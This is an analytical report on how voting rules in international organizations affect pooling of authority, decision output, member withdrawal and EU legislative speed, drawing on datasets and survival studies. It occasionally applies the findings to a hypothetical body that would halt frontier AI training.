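| States together, by qualified majority | 0.66 |
| States together, by simple majority | 1 |

A state gives up little authority to a majority vote if it can ignore the result, so two weights can reduce the value. The weight for bindingness is 1 if the decision binds the members, 0.75 if it binds them conditionally and 0.25 if it does not bind them. The weight for ratification, which is states' approval at home after the decision, is 1 if no ratification is necessary, 0.75 if ratification by some states binds all of them, 0.5 if the decision binds only the states that ratify it, and 0.25 if every state must ratify it. The bindingness weight applies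 only to budgets and policy, and the ratification weight only to admissions, constitutional changes and policy.

Applied to some real decisions, the method gives these results:

| Final decision | Voting rule | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO penalizes a member that has not paid | Simple majority (1) | None applies | 1 |
| IMO adopts a convention that binds states that ratify it | Simple majority (1) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
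| EU admits a new member, and all members ratify | Unanimity (0.33) | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation (SAARC) adopts a convention that binds states that ratify it | Consensus (0.33) | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| SAARC agrees a common project that binds nobody | Consensus (0.33) | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The remaining steps are averages. If SAARC's conventions and projects count as two policy streams, its final-decision score for policy making is the average of 0.17 and 0.08, or about 0.12. The coders score agenda setting the same way, then average the two stages to get the area's score. For instance, a binding budget that states draft by qualified majority and adopt by consensus scores about 0.5, the average of 0.66 and 0.33. The organization's pooling score is the average of its scores in the six areas.

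If several bodies of states must approve a decision, the final-decision score uses the body with the least majoritarian rule, because a state can most easily block the decision there. In the World Intellectual Property Organization, for example, one assembly approves constitutional amendments by simple majority, but only after two older unions within the organization have each passed them by a three-fourths majority.

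### What the score hides

A pooling score depends on whether decisions are binding and whether they need ratification, as well as on the voting rule. A binding decision by unanimity therefore scores higher (0.33) than a non-binding decision by simple majority (0.25). An organization that made every proposal and every decision by binding consensus, with no ratification, would score 0.33 overall. This is above the average of 0.29 for all the organizations and years from 1950 to 2010, even though every member would have a veto. Hooghe and Marks used an earlier scale in 2014 on which unanimity scored zero, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

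Because the six areas are weighted equally, the score also doesn't show which decisions a single state can block. For example, two AI halt bodies might take nearly all their decisions by binding consensus, but one can lift the halt by simple majority, while the other makes an exception only for its budget. Both would get a final-decision score of 0.44, yet a single state could block the lifting of the halt only in the second. An average over many decisions is better suited to studies such as *Decision-making in international organizations* (Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues, 2021), which relates institutional design to the amount of policy that organizations produce.

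The same averaging explains why the EU's score is lower than its reputation for majority voting would suggest, though Hooghe and colleagues still describe the EU as high on pooling. Admitting a member and changing the treaties both require unanimity and ratification by every state, so each scores 0.08, and together they count for a third of the final-decision score. If qualified majority voting (QMV) governed all four other areas, that score would still be only 0.47, and the EU also keeps unanimity for some policy.

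Agenda setting lowers the EU's pooling score further. Only the Commission can propose most EU laws, and because it is independent of the governments, this power counts as delegation rather than pooling. The EU had the most delegation of any organization in Hooghe and Marks's 2014 data, while the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had the most pooling. In the later dataset, the UN's educational and cultural organization (UNESCO) and the International Civil Aviation Organization have abolished the national veto in all six areas, and both have median pooling scores above 0.60.

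To find out whether QMV makes the EU pass laws faster, a researcher should therefore use the voting rule for each proposal rather than the EU's overall pooling score, which is much less informative.

### Large memberships and broad mandates

States give up their vetoes more readily on some decisions than on others. Between 1950 and 2010, the average pooling score was 0.44 for budgets, 0.21 for constitutional changes and 0.14 for suspending a member. Organizations need a budget every year, but a state can go decades without facing suspension and has a great deal to lose if it does. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an exception, since two-thirds majorities in its board and its general conference can suspend a member.

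Hooghe and Marks tested two explanations for why some organizations pool more authority than others, using a linear regression on 72 of them in 2010. They expected large organizations to pool more, to avoid deadlock, and organizations with broad mandates to pool less, because a government cannot foresee which decisions will cause it trouble at home. It is also plausible that small organizations pool more, because their members are often similar and have less reason to fear being in the minority.

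The number of members predicted pooling more strongly than the number of policy areas did. The standardized coefficients, which put the variables on a common scale, were 0.169 for the number of members (in logarithms) and -0.045 for the number of policy areas (out of a possible 25). The model also included the members' level of democracy, the inequality of power among them, and weighted voting or reserved seats for some states. Together, the five variables accounted for 65% of the variation in pooling.

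The model predicts that an organization with three to six members will require unanimity in all six decision areas, while one with a global membership will drop it in at least two or three. A specialized organization typically drops unanimity in three or four areas, but one that covers 20 kinds of policy keeps it in all but one. The Universal Postal Union, for instance, decides on policy and its budget by simple majority. The Economic Community of West African States, which handles matters from trade to peacekeeping, kept consensus in all six areas in these data.

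The result for size is more secure than that for scope. The coefficient for membership stayed between 0.17 and 0.19 when Hooghe and Marks changed the model, for example by measuring everything at founding or by separating regional from global bodies. The coefficient for scope was always negative, but it was significant only at the 10% level when they left out weighted voting. Large organizations also tend to have narrow mandates (correlation -0.55), which makes the two effects hard to separate.

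Europe's history offers some support for the argument about scope. In 1965 President de Gaulle brought the European Community to a standstill because he feared that majority voting would isolate France on agricultural policy, which transferred income to French farmers. Two decades later, a study by Margaret Thatcher's government found that majority voting posed the most risk to Britain in social and environmental policy, but recommended accepting more of it because vetoes on market reform were the greater danger. Both governments were estimating what they would lose under each voting rule in each policy area.

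The model badly predicts pooling in the Intergovernmental Organization for International Carriage by Rail (OTIF), which had only 47 members in 2010 but pooled far more authority than its size would suggest. OTIF coordinates standards for trains that cross borders. States lose a lot if their standards don't match, and usually risk little by accepting a standard they did not prefer. Neither size nor scope captures this difference in stakes, which may matter more than either.

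### The choice at the founding

Blake and Payton record the initial voting rules of 266 organizations founded between 1944 and 2005. Of these, 44% used majority rule with equal votes, 35% used unanimity or consensus, and 18% used weighted voting. The other nine organizations left the rule to be settled later.

This coding is much simpler than the MIA's. Blake and Payton record one rule for each organization, the one its main body uses for ordinary policy, and do not count later changes. But their data include many small organizations that researchers rarely study, and half of the organizations in the dataset began with fewer than ten members. They could not find the rule for 68 of the 334 organizations that fit their definition. The organizations they could code are more often economic, or have a major power among their founders, than the ones they could not.

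A multinomial logit model estimates the probability of each of the three rules from an organization's characteristics. The table shows how much each characteristic changes the probability of a rule, with the other characteristics held fixed.

| Characteristic of the organization | Rule that becomes more likely | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with international security | Unanimity | +48 points |
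| Economic, but not a bank, fund or commodity body | Unanimity | +36 points |
| Bank or fund | Weighted voting | +76 points |
| Regulates a commodity, such as oil | Weighted voting | +30 points |
| Has a major power among its founders | Weighted voting | +8 points |

Organizations with more founding members were also less likely to require unanimity. For an organization outside security and economics, with no major power among its founders, the probability of unanimity was about 50% with five founding members and 25% with fifteen. Above 40 members, it was close to zero, and the probability of majority rule was over 90%.

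Blake and Payton argue that states want four things from a voting rule but cannot have them all: control over decisions, membership by the important states, compliance with decisions, and a quick response when circumstances change. Unanimity is good for control and compliance but bad for speed. Majority rule is faster, but a state that expects to be outvoted may refuse to join or comply. Weighted voting attracts the states whose money or output the organization needs, but gives the others less reason to comply.

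The founders of the International Bauxite Association bargained in this way. Australia, the only developed country among them, opposed majority voting because the developing countries could have outvoted it. The others accepted unanimity so that Australia would join. A treaty to halt frontier AI could face the same difficulty. Its large potential membership would favor majority voting, but the few states that can train frontier systems could demand a veto or extra votes before signing.

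### Consensus and democratic members

Blake and Payton count consensus as unanimity. Gould (2016) separates the two in *What Consensus?*, a draft paper on 219 organizations. Consensus was the main way of deciding in 27.2% of organizations founded between 1945 and 1989, and in 60% of those founded between 1990 and 2012. Strict unanimity remained the least common rule. The growth in unanimity that Blake and Payton observed may therefore have been mostly growth in consensus.

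Consensus also means different things in different treaties. In the Organization of the Black Sea Economic Cooperation, it means that no member objects. In the International Renewable Energy Agency, a decision can count as consensus even if one or two members object. The International Monetary Fund's chair looks for a position whose supporters have enough votes to win a formal vote. A single state could block a decision under the Black Sea rule but not under the other two, so treating all three as vetoes would be a mistake.

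Gould thinks consensus is mainly a way to avoid public votes, which suits elected leaders who want to make deals without voters knowing what they conceded. In a logit model, organizations with more democratic founders used consensus more often. The predicted probability of using it rose from 38.8% to 62.3% when the founders' average democracy score rose from slightly below the middle of the scale to near the top. But the data record only who founded the organizations, not why they chose consensus. The model also has no variable for security, although peace and security bodies use consensus more than any other type (64% of them do). Democracies might just have founded more of the types of organization that customarily use consensus.

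For years, the evidence that democracies accept more majority voting than autocracies was weak. Other researchers had expected this difference because autocrats should be more afraid of losing control, but Blake and Payton found no significant relationship between democracy and the voting rule. In *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, Tallberg and Vikberg (2025) review similar results, including a study of about 400 founding treaties in which authoritarian organizations used majority decisions about as much as democratic ones.

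Tallberg and Vikberg argue that these studies grouped together two types of organization. A general-purpose organization, such as the EU or the African Union, has an open-ended mandate and can take on new subjects. A task-specific one, such as the World Health Organization, is confined to a particular problem. Majority voting is more dangerous for an autocrat in a general-purpose organization, because a majority could extend cooperation to human rights or elections. In a task-specific organization, democracies and autocracies face similar gains and risks.

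In 17 general-purpose organizations, pooling, as measured by MIA scores, tended to rise between 1950 and 2019 as their members became more democratic. There was no such relationship in 23 task-specific organizations. The analysis followed changes within each organization, so lasting differences between organizations could not produce the result. The pattern also held in a larger sample of 74 organizations.

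This does not necessarily contradict Gould, since an organization can have a majority rule in its treaty and still prefer to decide by consensus. It also suggests that a mix of democracies and autocracies would not by itself rule out majority voting in an AI halt body with a narrow mandate. A body that could extend its authority from training runs to, say, online speech would probably meet more resistance from autocracies.

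### Why a simple comparison misleads

These patterns make it risky to compare the average majority-rule organization with the average unanimity organization. Majority-rule organizations are more often large and specialized, while unanimity organizations are more often small and more often deal with security or general economic policy. The two groups would probably decide at different speeds even if they used the same rule.

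Suppose technical decisions take 6 months and security decisions take 24, whatever the voting rule. Ten organizations use majority voting and ten use unanimity, and each makes one decision.

| | Majority voting | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Technical organizations (6 months) | 8 | 3 |
| Security organizations (24 months) | 2 | 7 |
| Average time to decide | 9.6 months | 18.6 months |

In this example, unanimity appears to double the time needed, although the rule has no effect. Comparing technical bodies only with each other, and security bodies only with each other, would reveal the mistake. Size could bias the comparison in the other direction, since large organizations find it harder to agree.

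Researchers can adjust for the number of members, the breadth of the mandate and the subject. The stakes of a decision are harder to measure, since "security" covers both a minor exchange of information and a decision to go to war. If governments keep the veto for the most contentious decisions within each subject, these adjustments will not remove all of the bias.

The yearly MIA scores also let researchers follow the same organization over time. Between 1950 and 2010, pooling rose in 37 of the 76 organizations, fell in 12 and did not change in 27. Some changes were large, such as OTIF's rise from 0.04 to 0.54. But with a few exceptions, organizations in the top third for pooling had high scores from the start and barely changed. The before-and-after evidence therefore comes mostly from organizations that began with little or moderate pooling, and researchers can learn little from it about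 how the most majoritarian ones would have performed if their members had kept the veto.

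## Voting rules and the output of thirty organizations

Sommerer and colleagues used yearly pooling scores to check whether organizations adopt more decisions after their members give up vetoes. Their sample covers 30 organizations from 1980 to 2011, half of them global and half regional. Half have a single task, and the rest deal with many subjects.

They counted the decisions of each organization's main intergovernmental body, such as the EU Council or the General Assembly of the Organization of American States (OAS). For the UN, they used the Security Council. They left out lower committees and secretariats, which may publish drafts of what the main body later adopts, to avoid counting the same decision twice.

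The pooling score averages the rules for all kinds of decisions, so a reform can raise the score without affecting the everyday decisions that probably make up most of the count.

### Growth instead of volume

The EU Council adopts several hundred decisions a year, and the International Whaling Commission adopts about a dozen at most. This gap in raw counts would hide the much smaller changes that might follow a new voting rule, so Sommerer and colleagues compare each organization's output with its own past output.

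The short-term index compares a year's output with that of the previous three years, and the long-term index compares it with the average of all earlier years in the data. On both indexes, a score of 1 means no change and a higher score means growth.

The African Union shows how the two indices differ. It replaced the Organization of African Unity in 2002, and its output grew for several years, so both indices rose at first. When output leveled off, the short-term index fell because output in the three previous years was now high too, but the long-term index kept rising. The long-term index is better for finding a lasting effect of a new voting rule, and the short-term index is better for finding disruption just after the change.

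Both indices use the logarithm of the number of decisions. This reduces the influence of extreme years, but it makes the units easy to misread. A rise of 0.04 does not mean 4% more decisions. The paper equates a rise of 0.04 in the EU with about 120 decisions, which would be 4% of 3,000, far more than the Council adopts. The figures make sense if the index is the logarithm of this year's count divided by the average logarithm of earlier counts. The same score then means a larger percentage increase in a busier organization:

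| Usual decisions per year | Decisions at an index of 1.04 | Decisions at an index of 1.14 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 13 | 17 |
| 100 | 120 | 190 |
| 500 | 640 | 1,190 |

### What the comparison removes

The regression includes a separate constant, or fixed effect, for each organization and for each year. The organization effects control for whatever stays the same about an organization throughout the period, such as its subject matter or a long-standing attachment to consensus. This deals with a large part of the selection problem. The year effects control for events that affected all the organizations, such as the economic crisis of 2009.

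The model also adjusts for factors that change over time, including the number of members, policy areas and staff, the share of members that are democracies, media attention, and how similarly the members vote in the UN General Assembly. It tests whether an organization's output index tends to be higher in years when its own pooling score is higher.

Fixed effects cannot control for changes that happen in one organization at the same time as the new voting rule, such as its members' views converging. If an organization's authority and output both grow steadily for decades, the two will also be positively correlated, even if neither causes the other.

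Reforms also tend to change several features of an organization at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the voting rule. Sommerer and colleagues track three features: pooling, delegation, and access for outside groups such as charities, companies and scientific bodies. More than two-thirds of the reforms in their data changed more than one of these features, and more than half changed all three.

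### The size of the effect

More pooling was associated with higher output in the long run. The coefficient on pooling is 0.561 for the long-term index, so moving from the first quartile of pooling (0.12) to the third (0.37) raises the index by 0.25 × 0.561, or 0.14. In an organization that usually adopts 100 decisions a year, this would mean about 190 decisions.

The effect is large, but the estimate is imprecise. Its standard error of 0.239 implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.26 for the rise in the index. The organization with 100 decisions might therefore end up with anywhere from 110 to 330. On the short-term index, the coefficient is smaller (0.267) and could easily be due to chance.

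A rise of 0.25 in pooling is also a very large reform. To achieve it by replacing consensus with a qualified majority, an organization would have to make that change in four or five of the six decision areas, for both proposals and final decisions, even if every decision were binding and needed no ratification. When the OAS changed its rules in 2002, its pooling score rose about half as much, from 0.29 to 0.41. In the model, a rise of that size is associated with an increase of 0.07 in the index.

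The paper's example is the Lisbon Treaty, which raised the EU's pooling score from 0.22 to 0.27. Sommerer and colleagues write that their model predicts a rise of 0.05 in the long-term index. This looks like a mistake, because multiplying the 0.05 increase in pooling by the coefficient of 0.561 gives only 0.03, and even the highest pooling coefficient in their long-term models (0.724) gives less than 0.04. The index rose by 0.04 from 2010 to 2011, slightly more than the corrected prediction. One year in one organization is weak evidence either way, particularly as the treaty also gave the European Parliament more power over legislation.

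### How firm the result is

The long-term result holds when Sommerer and colleagues leave out the UN and the EU, the years before the end of the Cold War, the most extreme scores, or the organizations that publish only summaries of their meetings.

The finding on pooling weakens in other tests. Without the year effects, the coefficient on pooling is still positive but no longer significant. This is a weakness because the finding depends on how the model treats trends that all the organizations share. Pooling also loses significance without the organization effects, but this matters less because removing them brings back the comparison between different kinds of organization, where selection bias is greatest.

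The coefficient also falls to about zero (-0.108) when the model lets the effect of pooling vary with delegation, but that coefficient describes an organization with no delegation. At a delegation score of 0.25, which is the third quartile, the estimated effect of pooling is 0.63, close to the main result. The difference could be due to chance, but Sommerer and colleagues predicted the opposite, that majority voting would help most where governments had delegated little. The Organization of Islamic Cooperation fits the estimate better than the prediction, because in 2007 it moved to more pooling and almost no delegation, and its output fell.

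More majority voting may even reduce output at first. In one model, the effect of a recent rise in pooling on the short-term index depends on how much the organization already pools:

*effect per unit of added pooling = -2.351 + 6.462 × pooling score*

Raising the score has a negative effect below about 0.36, where nearly three-quarters of the observations fall. If an organization at 0.12 added 0.10, its index would fall by about 0.16 points the following year, while the same increase at 0.50 would raise the index by about 0.09. The paper gives the Arab Maghreb Union in 1991 as an example of the decrease and the African Union in 2004 as an example of the increase. Both coefficients in the formula are only just significant at the 5% level.

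Governments used to consensus may need time to learn how to build majorities, which would explain the dip. If so, a new AI halt body could avoid the dip by starting with majority voting, since its members would not have to unlearn an earlier rule.

### Delegation and outside groups

Sommerer and colleagues found that delegation lowers output, although they had expected it to raise output because a secretariat can draft proposals and find compromises. Moving from the first quartile of delegation (0.08) to the third (0.25) lowers the short-term index from 1.14 to 1.02. They estimate that the International Whaling Commission, which passed six resolutions in 1991, would have passed four with more delegation.

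Moving from the first to the third quartile on delegation lowers the long-term index by about 0.10 points, so a reform that moved an organization that far on both pooling and delegation would gain only about 0.04 overall. Such combined reforms are common, so majority voting often comes with delegation, which appears to offset much of its benefit.

Governments may make fewer decisions in the long term after delegating power because they spend time supervising the body they have empowered. Or the body may make decisions that governments used to make, so that the organization as a whole decides just as much. Sommerer and colleagues doubt the second explanation because delegating the final decision had no significant effect. The long-term loss came from delegating the settlement of disputes. Even so, the count omits anything a secretariat decides alone, such as suspending a training run.

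The effect of giving outside groups access depended on the voting rule. Moving from the first to the third quartile of access lowered the long-term index by 0.17 in the organizations with the least pooling and raised it by 0.24 in those with the most. Sommerer and colleagues suggest that a single government can use its veto to discard what outside groups contribute.

Vikberg, in *Non-State Participation and Policy-Making Performance in International Organizations*, measured how many outside groups actually took part in 15 bodies of eight organizations between 1975 and 2017. Participation had no general effect on output. It was associated with higher output when the groups could take an active part, for example by speaking in meetings, and when fairly few of them took part.

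The study's design would also suit research on voting rules. Most of its organizations contribute two bodies, so Vikberg can compare bodies within the same organization in the same year. If one body voted by majority and the other by consensus, this comparison would remove the influence of anything that affected the whole organization, such as a sudden enthusiasm for cooperation, but it would not remove selection within the organization.

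### Whether more decisions are better

An organization can raise its output by adopting more trivial decisions or splitting one decision into five, and lower it by putting the same content into fewer texts. Sommerer and colleagues accept that such cases may exist, but consider it more reasonable to start by assuming that growth in output means smoother decision-making. They cite the UN Security Council, which became more productive in the 1990s, when the great powers vetoed fewer proposals, and the WTO, whose output fell as its members became deadlocked over the Doha Round of trade talks.

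These examples support the measure but not the argument about voting rules, because neither organization changed its rule. The Security Council's permanent members had the same vetoes in 1995 as in 1985. Output rose and fell with how much governments agreed, and these swings may be much larger than any change a new voting rule could produce.

The regression adjusts for the share of decisions that are binding, which is only a rough guide to their importance. Lundgren and colleagues' 2023 dataset allows a better test. It sorts each act into one of five types, so a researcher could count only acts that regulate what states do, excluding administrative acts and declarations. When three coders classified the same random sample of acts, they agreed 81% of the time on average. However, the dataset covers only organizations that deal with several subjects, so it provides little evidence about a body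 with one narrow task, such as overseeing an AI halt.

Diana Panke, Franziska Hohlstein and Gurur Polat also compared the output of international organizations in *Why International Organizations Differ in their Output Productivity* (2022). Vikberg lists it among the studies in which outside participation had a negative effect or none.

### Rules on paper and autonomy in practice

An organization could adopt many decisions and still achieve little. In *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), Lall looked at performance more broadly, using ratings of 53 organizations by the governments of Britain, Australia, the Netherlands, Sweden and Denmark. Most of these ratings cover whether an organization meets its goals, spends money well and responds to the people it affects.

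Lall argues that member states are the main threat to an international organization's performance. They set one up to pursue a shared aim but later use it for their own ends, and nobody can force them to follow its formal rules. Organizations should therefore perform better when they can choose their policies without interference.

To test this, Lall scored each organization's autonomy out of six, giving up to one point for each of these features: its staff propose policies, its staff draft the budget, its staff set the agenda, its members decide by majority vote, it receives donations from outside governments, and it earns its own income. Lall calculated one version of the score from the written rules and another from financial records and a survey of the organizations' heads about what happens in practice.

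The two versions often disagree. Their correlation is 0.35, and after rounding they differ in almost four-fifths of the organizations.

| | Autonomy in practice | Autonomy on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average rating (on a scale from 0 to 1) per extra point | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| Significant results, out of six measures of performance | 5 | 0 |

Two food agencies in Rome show how practice can differ from formal voting rules. The constitution of the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) provides for majority votes on most questions and a two-thirds majority on a few, such as the size of the budget, but its members almost always decide by consensus, even on the budget. One official told Lall that "the rules say one thing, but member states do something else." The World Food Programme's rules allow a vote only if consensus fails, yet its board often votes on politically sensitive matters.

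The FAO's written rules rely more on majority voting than the World Food Programme's do, but the Programme uses majority voting more when governments disagree. Among 50 organizations rated by Britain or Australia, the Programme had the eighth-highest average rating and the FAO the fifth-lowest.

Majority voting may not have caused the difference. It contributes only one of the six points, and the Programme's staff also have far more control over policy and the budget. Organizations might also earn more freedom by performing well. Lall tried to rule this out by using the technical difficulty of an organization's work to predict its autonomy, and the result held. But this method works only if technical difficulty affects performance solely through autonomy, which nobody can verify.

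Lall's findings and those of Sommerer and colleagues can both be right. Organizations with more formal autonomy may perform no better than others, even if an individual organization adopts more decisions after it drops the veto. If governments sometimes ignore a new voting rule, the rise of 0.14 is an average over reforms that changed behavior and reforms that did not, so the effect of actually voting by majority could be larger. Sommerer and colleagues suggest that their focus on formal rules may explain some of their weak results.

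### Whether outvoted members leave

A government that cannot block a decision can still leave the organization. *International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations* (Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild 2021) examines 188 withdrawals between 1945 and 2014. Members were more than twice as likely to leave organizations that made binding decisions by majority vote as to leave others. They were also more likely to leave organizations with more delegation.

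Withdrawals are rare, with about one for every 860 years of membership in the data. At that rate, an organization with 50 members would lose one about every 17 years, or about every nine years if the rate doubled.

The effect of pooling was strongest for democracies, especially when their preferences were far from other members' preferences. For autocracies, the effect was not clearly different from zero. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild argue that elected governments have more to fear from voters when an organization overrules them. They cite Britain's departure from UNESCO in 1985, after a majority of members rejected British proposals for reform.

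The evidence that majority voting causes departures is weaker than the evidence on output. The data on voting rules come from Blake and Payton, who recorded only each organization's initial rule, so the study compares different organizations and cannot follow one before and after a reform. Organizations that adopt majority voting may also make leaving easier. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* reports that founding treaties tend to contain either veto rights or exit clauses, perhaps because one can replace the other. But the effect of pooling remained when Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild adjusted for whether a treaty had an exit clause.

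Which state leaves can matter more than how many leave. In Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild's main model, the odds that a member would withdraw were about 20 times higher if the organization's largest economy had left the year before. If an AI halt body outvoted the United States or China and that country left, several other members could follow.

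## Voting rules and the speed of European Union legislation

The EU is the best-studied case of how voting rules affect speed, for two reasons. First, the Council of the EU decides some proposals by unanimity and others by qualified majority voting (QMV), so researchers can compare the two rules among the same governments. Second, the European Commission dates its proposals and the Council dates its decisions, so researchers can measure how long thousands of proposals took.

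The selection problem remains, since unanimity applies mostly to sensitive subjects. Golub (1999), in *In the Shadow of the Vote?*, notes that the voting rule depends on the treaty article behind a proposal, and that the Commission makes the first choice of article. If the Commission looks for an article that allows a majority vote whenever it expects a government to resist, some of the most difficult proposals will fall under qualified majority voting (QMV).

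### Timing proposals that are still pending

These studies mainly use the hazard rate, which is the chance that the Council adopts a proposal in the next short period if it is still pending. Suppose a council receives ten proposals on 1 January, and the data end on 31 March.

| Month | Pending at the start | Adopted | Hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| February | 8 | 4 | 50% |
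| March | 4 | 1 | 25% |

Three of the ten proposals are still pending when the data end, so they are censored observations. The seven adopted proposals took 1.9 months on average, if each is counted as lasting until the end of the month it was adopted. The average for all ten must be more than 2.2 months, because each pending proposal will take more than three months.

Survival analysis, also called event history analysis, avoids this mistake by using hazard rates. The three undecided proposals count as pending in every month, so they lower the hazard rates even though nobody knows when they will end. The median also avoids the mistake here. The fifth and sixth adoptions both came in February, so it is two months whatever happens to the last three.

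### The first 300 days

Schulz and König gathered the Commission's 5,183 proposals for binding EU laws from 1984 to 1994 and followed them until the end of 1995. By then, the Council had decided 3,708 of them. The median time from proposal to decision was 156 days, but 14.5% of the decided proposals took a year or more. A 1984 proposal on exemptions from value-added tax took 3,626 days.

Schulz and König estimate that proposals under unanimity were pending about 4.8 times as long as comparable proposals under qualified majority voting (95% confidence interval about 3.9 to 5.9). They model the logarithm of the time a proposal was pending, and the coefficient on the voting rule is 1.574 (standard error 0.103), so the multiplier is exp(1.574) = 4.83. The model adjusts for the year, the type of law, the role of the European Parliament and four main policy areas, including agriculture and trade.

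Those policy areas are broad. Agriculture and trade accounted for more than two-thirds of the proposals, and Golub points out that the Council often adopts routine regulations in bulk, for instance to update farm prices and customs quotas. Adjusting for "agriculture" cannot separate a yearly price update from an overhaul of farm subsidies. If the Council handled most of the routine regulations by QMV, part of the 4.8-fold difference would be due to their routine nature rather than the voting rule.

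Among proposals that had been pending for less than 300 days, the raw hazard rate was much higher under QMV than under unanimity. After 300 days the two rates were about equal, so a proposal of that age was about as likely to pass in the following week under either rule.

This is consistent with the estimate of 4.8, because the log-logistic model that Schulz and König chose lets the hazard rates of two groups converge as proposals age, and QMV had already cleared many more proposals by day 300. But it suggests that QMV mainly speeds up proposals that few governments oppose. Those left after ten months may have enough opponents to form a blocking minority, in which case QMV does little to speed them up. A proposal to lift an AI halt could easily be one of these.

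### Majority voting with a stronger Parliament

The EU usually gave the Parliament more power when it extended QMV. Before 1987, the Parliament could only give a non-binding opinion on a proposal, under the consultation procedure. The Single European Act of 1987 extended QMV and introduced the cooperation procedure, under which only a unanimous Council could override the Parliament's rejection of a law. The Maastricht Treaty, in force from 1993, added codecision, which gave the Parliament a full veto.

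In Schulz and König's model, a formal role for the Parliament multiplies the duration by exp(1.351) = 3.86. Changing both rules together therefore multiplies it by exp(1.351 − 1.574) = 0.80. The table applies this calculation to a regulation proposed in 1988 outside the four main policy areas. The figures are calculated from the published estimates, and Schulz and König do not report them.

| Council's rule | Parliament's role | Time relative to unanimity | Estimated median |
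|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Consulted | 1 | 1,110 days |
| QMV | Consulted | 0.21 | 230 days |
| QMV | Formal role | 0.80 | 888 days |

A proposal that gained both QMV and a formal role for the Parliament would thus take about a fifth less time than before. But if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of new to old decision time runs from 0.55 to 1.17, so the combined reform could have made decisions slightly slower.

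The Parliament's new powers nearly always came with QMV, so hardly any proposals combined a formal role for the Parliament with unanimity. The large reduction in time in the second row of the table comes from comparing proposals under unanimity with those under QMV and consultation, such as the many farm and trade measures. The much smaller reduction in the third row applies to policy areas where the Parliament gained a veto at the same time as member states lost theirs.

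This fits the spatial model, in which a second body's veto can undo much of the benefit of dropping unanimity. For an AI halt body, the second body might be a scientific panel that had to certify each decision.

### The dispute over samples and methods

Schulz and König contradicted Sloot and Verschuren (1990), who had studied proposals from five years between 1975 and 1986 and found that the voting rule had no effect on speed. Sloot and Verschuren used ordinary regression, which cannot include proposals that are still undecided, and did not adjust for policy area. Schulz and König suggest the method as one possible reason for the null result. If proposals under unanimity were more likely to remain undecided, leaving out undecided proposals would have removed many of the longest delays.

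Golub changed the sample as well as the method. Regulations and decisions are often routine, so Golub used only directives, which set goals that each state must put into its own law. The data cover 1,262 directives that the Commission proposed from 1974 to 1995. By the end of 1996, the Council had adopted 1,006 of them, the Commission had withdrawn 121, and 135 were still pending.

Golub also dealt with a problem that Schulz and König had ignored. A directive proposed in 1985 under unanimity might have come under QMV in 1987 and passed in 1988, so it would be wrong to count all three years as time under unanimity. Golub therefore stopped counting time at each treaty reform and treated any proposal still pending on that date as censored.

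With these changes, the effect of QMV varied greatly over time. From 1974 to 1979, directives under QMV took 74% less time than those under unanimity, which is close to Schulz and König's estimate. After 1979, they took only 13% less. This later difference could be due to chance, although Golub describes it as significant. It equals 0.14 on the logarithmic scale, and the two coefficients used to calculate it both have larger standard errors (0.207 and 0.328).

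Golub attributes the change to Margaret Thatcher, who became British prime minister in 1979 and quarreled with the other governments over the EU's budget. The time needed to adopt directives rose by 38% under unanimity and by 362% under QMV. The increase under QMV is hard to explain by one government's hostility, because Britain could not have blocked a qualified majority alone. Golub's variable marks every proposal made from 1979 onwards, so it would also pick up the effects of anything else that changed around then.

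The two studies' estimates imply very different effects for the combined reform. The following table shows the results of multiplying the estimates as before, leaving out Golub's terms that were not significant.

| Factor by which time changes | Schulz and König | Golub, after 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| From unanimity to QMV | 0.21 | 0.87 |
| From consultation to cooperation | 3.86 (any formal role) | 2.47 |
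| Both together | 0.80 | 2.14 |

Golub estimates that moving a directive from unanimity and consultation to QMV and cooperation would have more than doubled the time it took, which supports Golub's conclusion that the treaty reforms slowed EU legislation. By 1988, more than 80% of new directives came under QMV, but the median time rose somewhat between 1987 and 1991 and then rose sharply. The backlog of undecided directives grew by a seventh between 1986 and 1992.

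Golub also checked whether QMV had released proposals that a veto had held up. The median age of the directives the Council adopted in 1987 fell to its lowest level in the data, whereas it would have jumped if the Council had adopted many old proposals that year. This is good evidence against a sudden release, though it does not rule out a slower one.

*Divergence or convergence?* (König 2007) extended the earlier data to 9,131 proposals of all binding types from 1984 to 1999 and added a measure of how far apart the governments were. König used the election manifestos of governing parties to place each government on a scale for each main policy area, then measured the distance between the two most extreme governments. In agriculture, trade and the internal market, proposals took longer when that distance was larger.

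The estimated effect of the voting rule is smaller when the model includes disagreement. König's coefficient of about 0.755 implies that proposals under unanimity took 2.1 times as long as those under QMV, compared with 4.8 times in the earlier study. The estimated delay from the Parliament's involvement falls much further, from 286% to about 16%. But the paper is inconsistent about the direction of these effects. According to its abstract and conclusion, QMV speeds up decisions, but according to one sentence in the results, it prolongs them. The published coding of the variable is also hard to reconcile with the conclusion. The 2.1 estimate is therefore weaker evidence than its large sample suggests.

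In the same year, Golub (2007) argued in *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making* that all four earlier studies using survival analysis had serious methodological problems. Using a new model and a larger set of directives, Golub found that QMV had sped up decision-making throughout the EU's history, and that more power for the Parliament had slowed it.

The new model let the effect of each factor change as a proposal aged. Many survival models assume that a factor multiplies the hazard rate by the same amount on day 10 and on day 1,000. Golub allowed the effect of QMV to vary with the logarithm of time and found that its advantage was greatest at first and shrank later. Schulz and König's raw hazard rates followed the same pattern, so the two sides agree on this point despite their different samples.

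Golub and Steunenberg (2007), in *How Time Affects EU Decision-Making*, revised several of these results using the same kind of model. They found that the delay from cooperation outweighed the benefit of QMV for a proposal's first eight months. The two effects canceled out over the next eight months, and after sixteen months QMV had the stronger effect. If they are right, no single number such as 0.80 or 2.14 can describe the combined reform's effect, because the reform delays easy proposals and speeds up the slowest ones.

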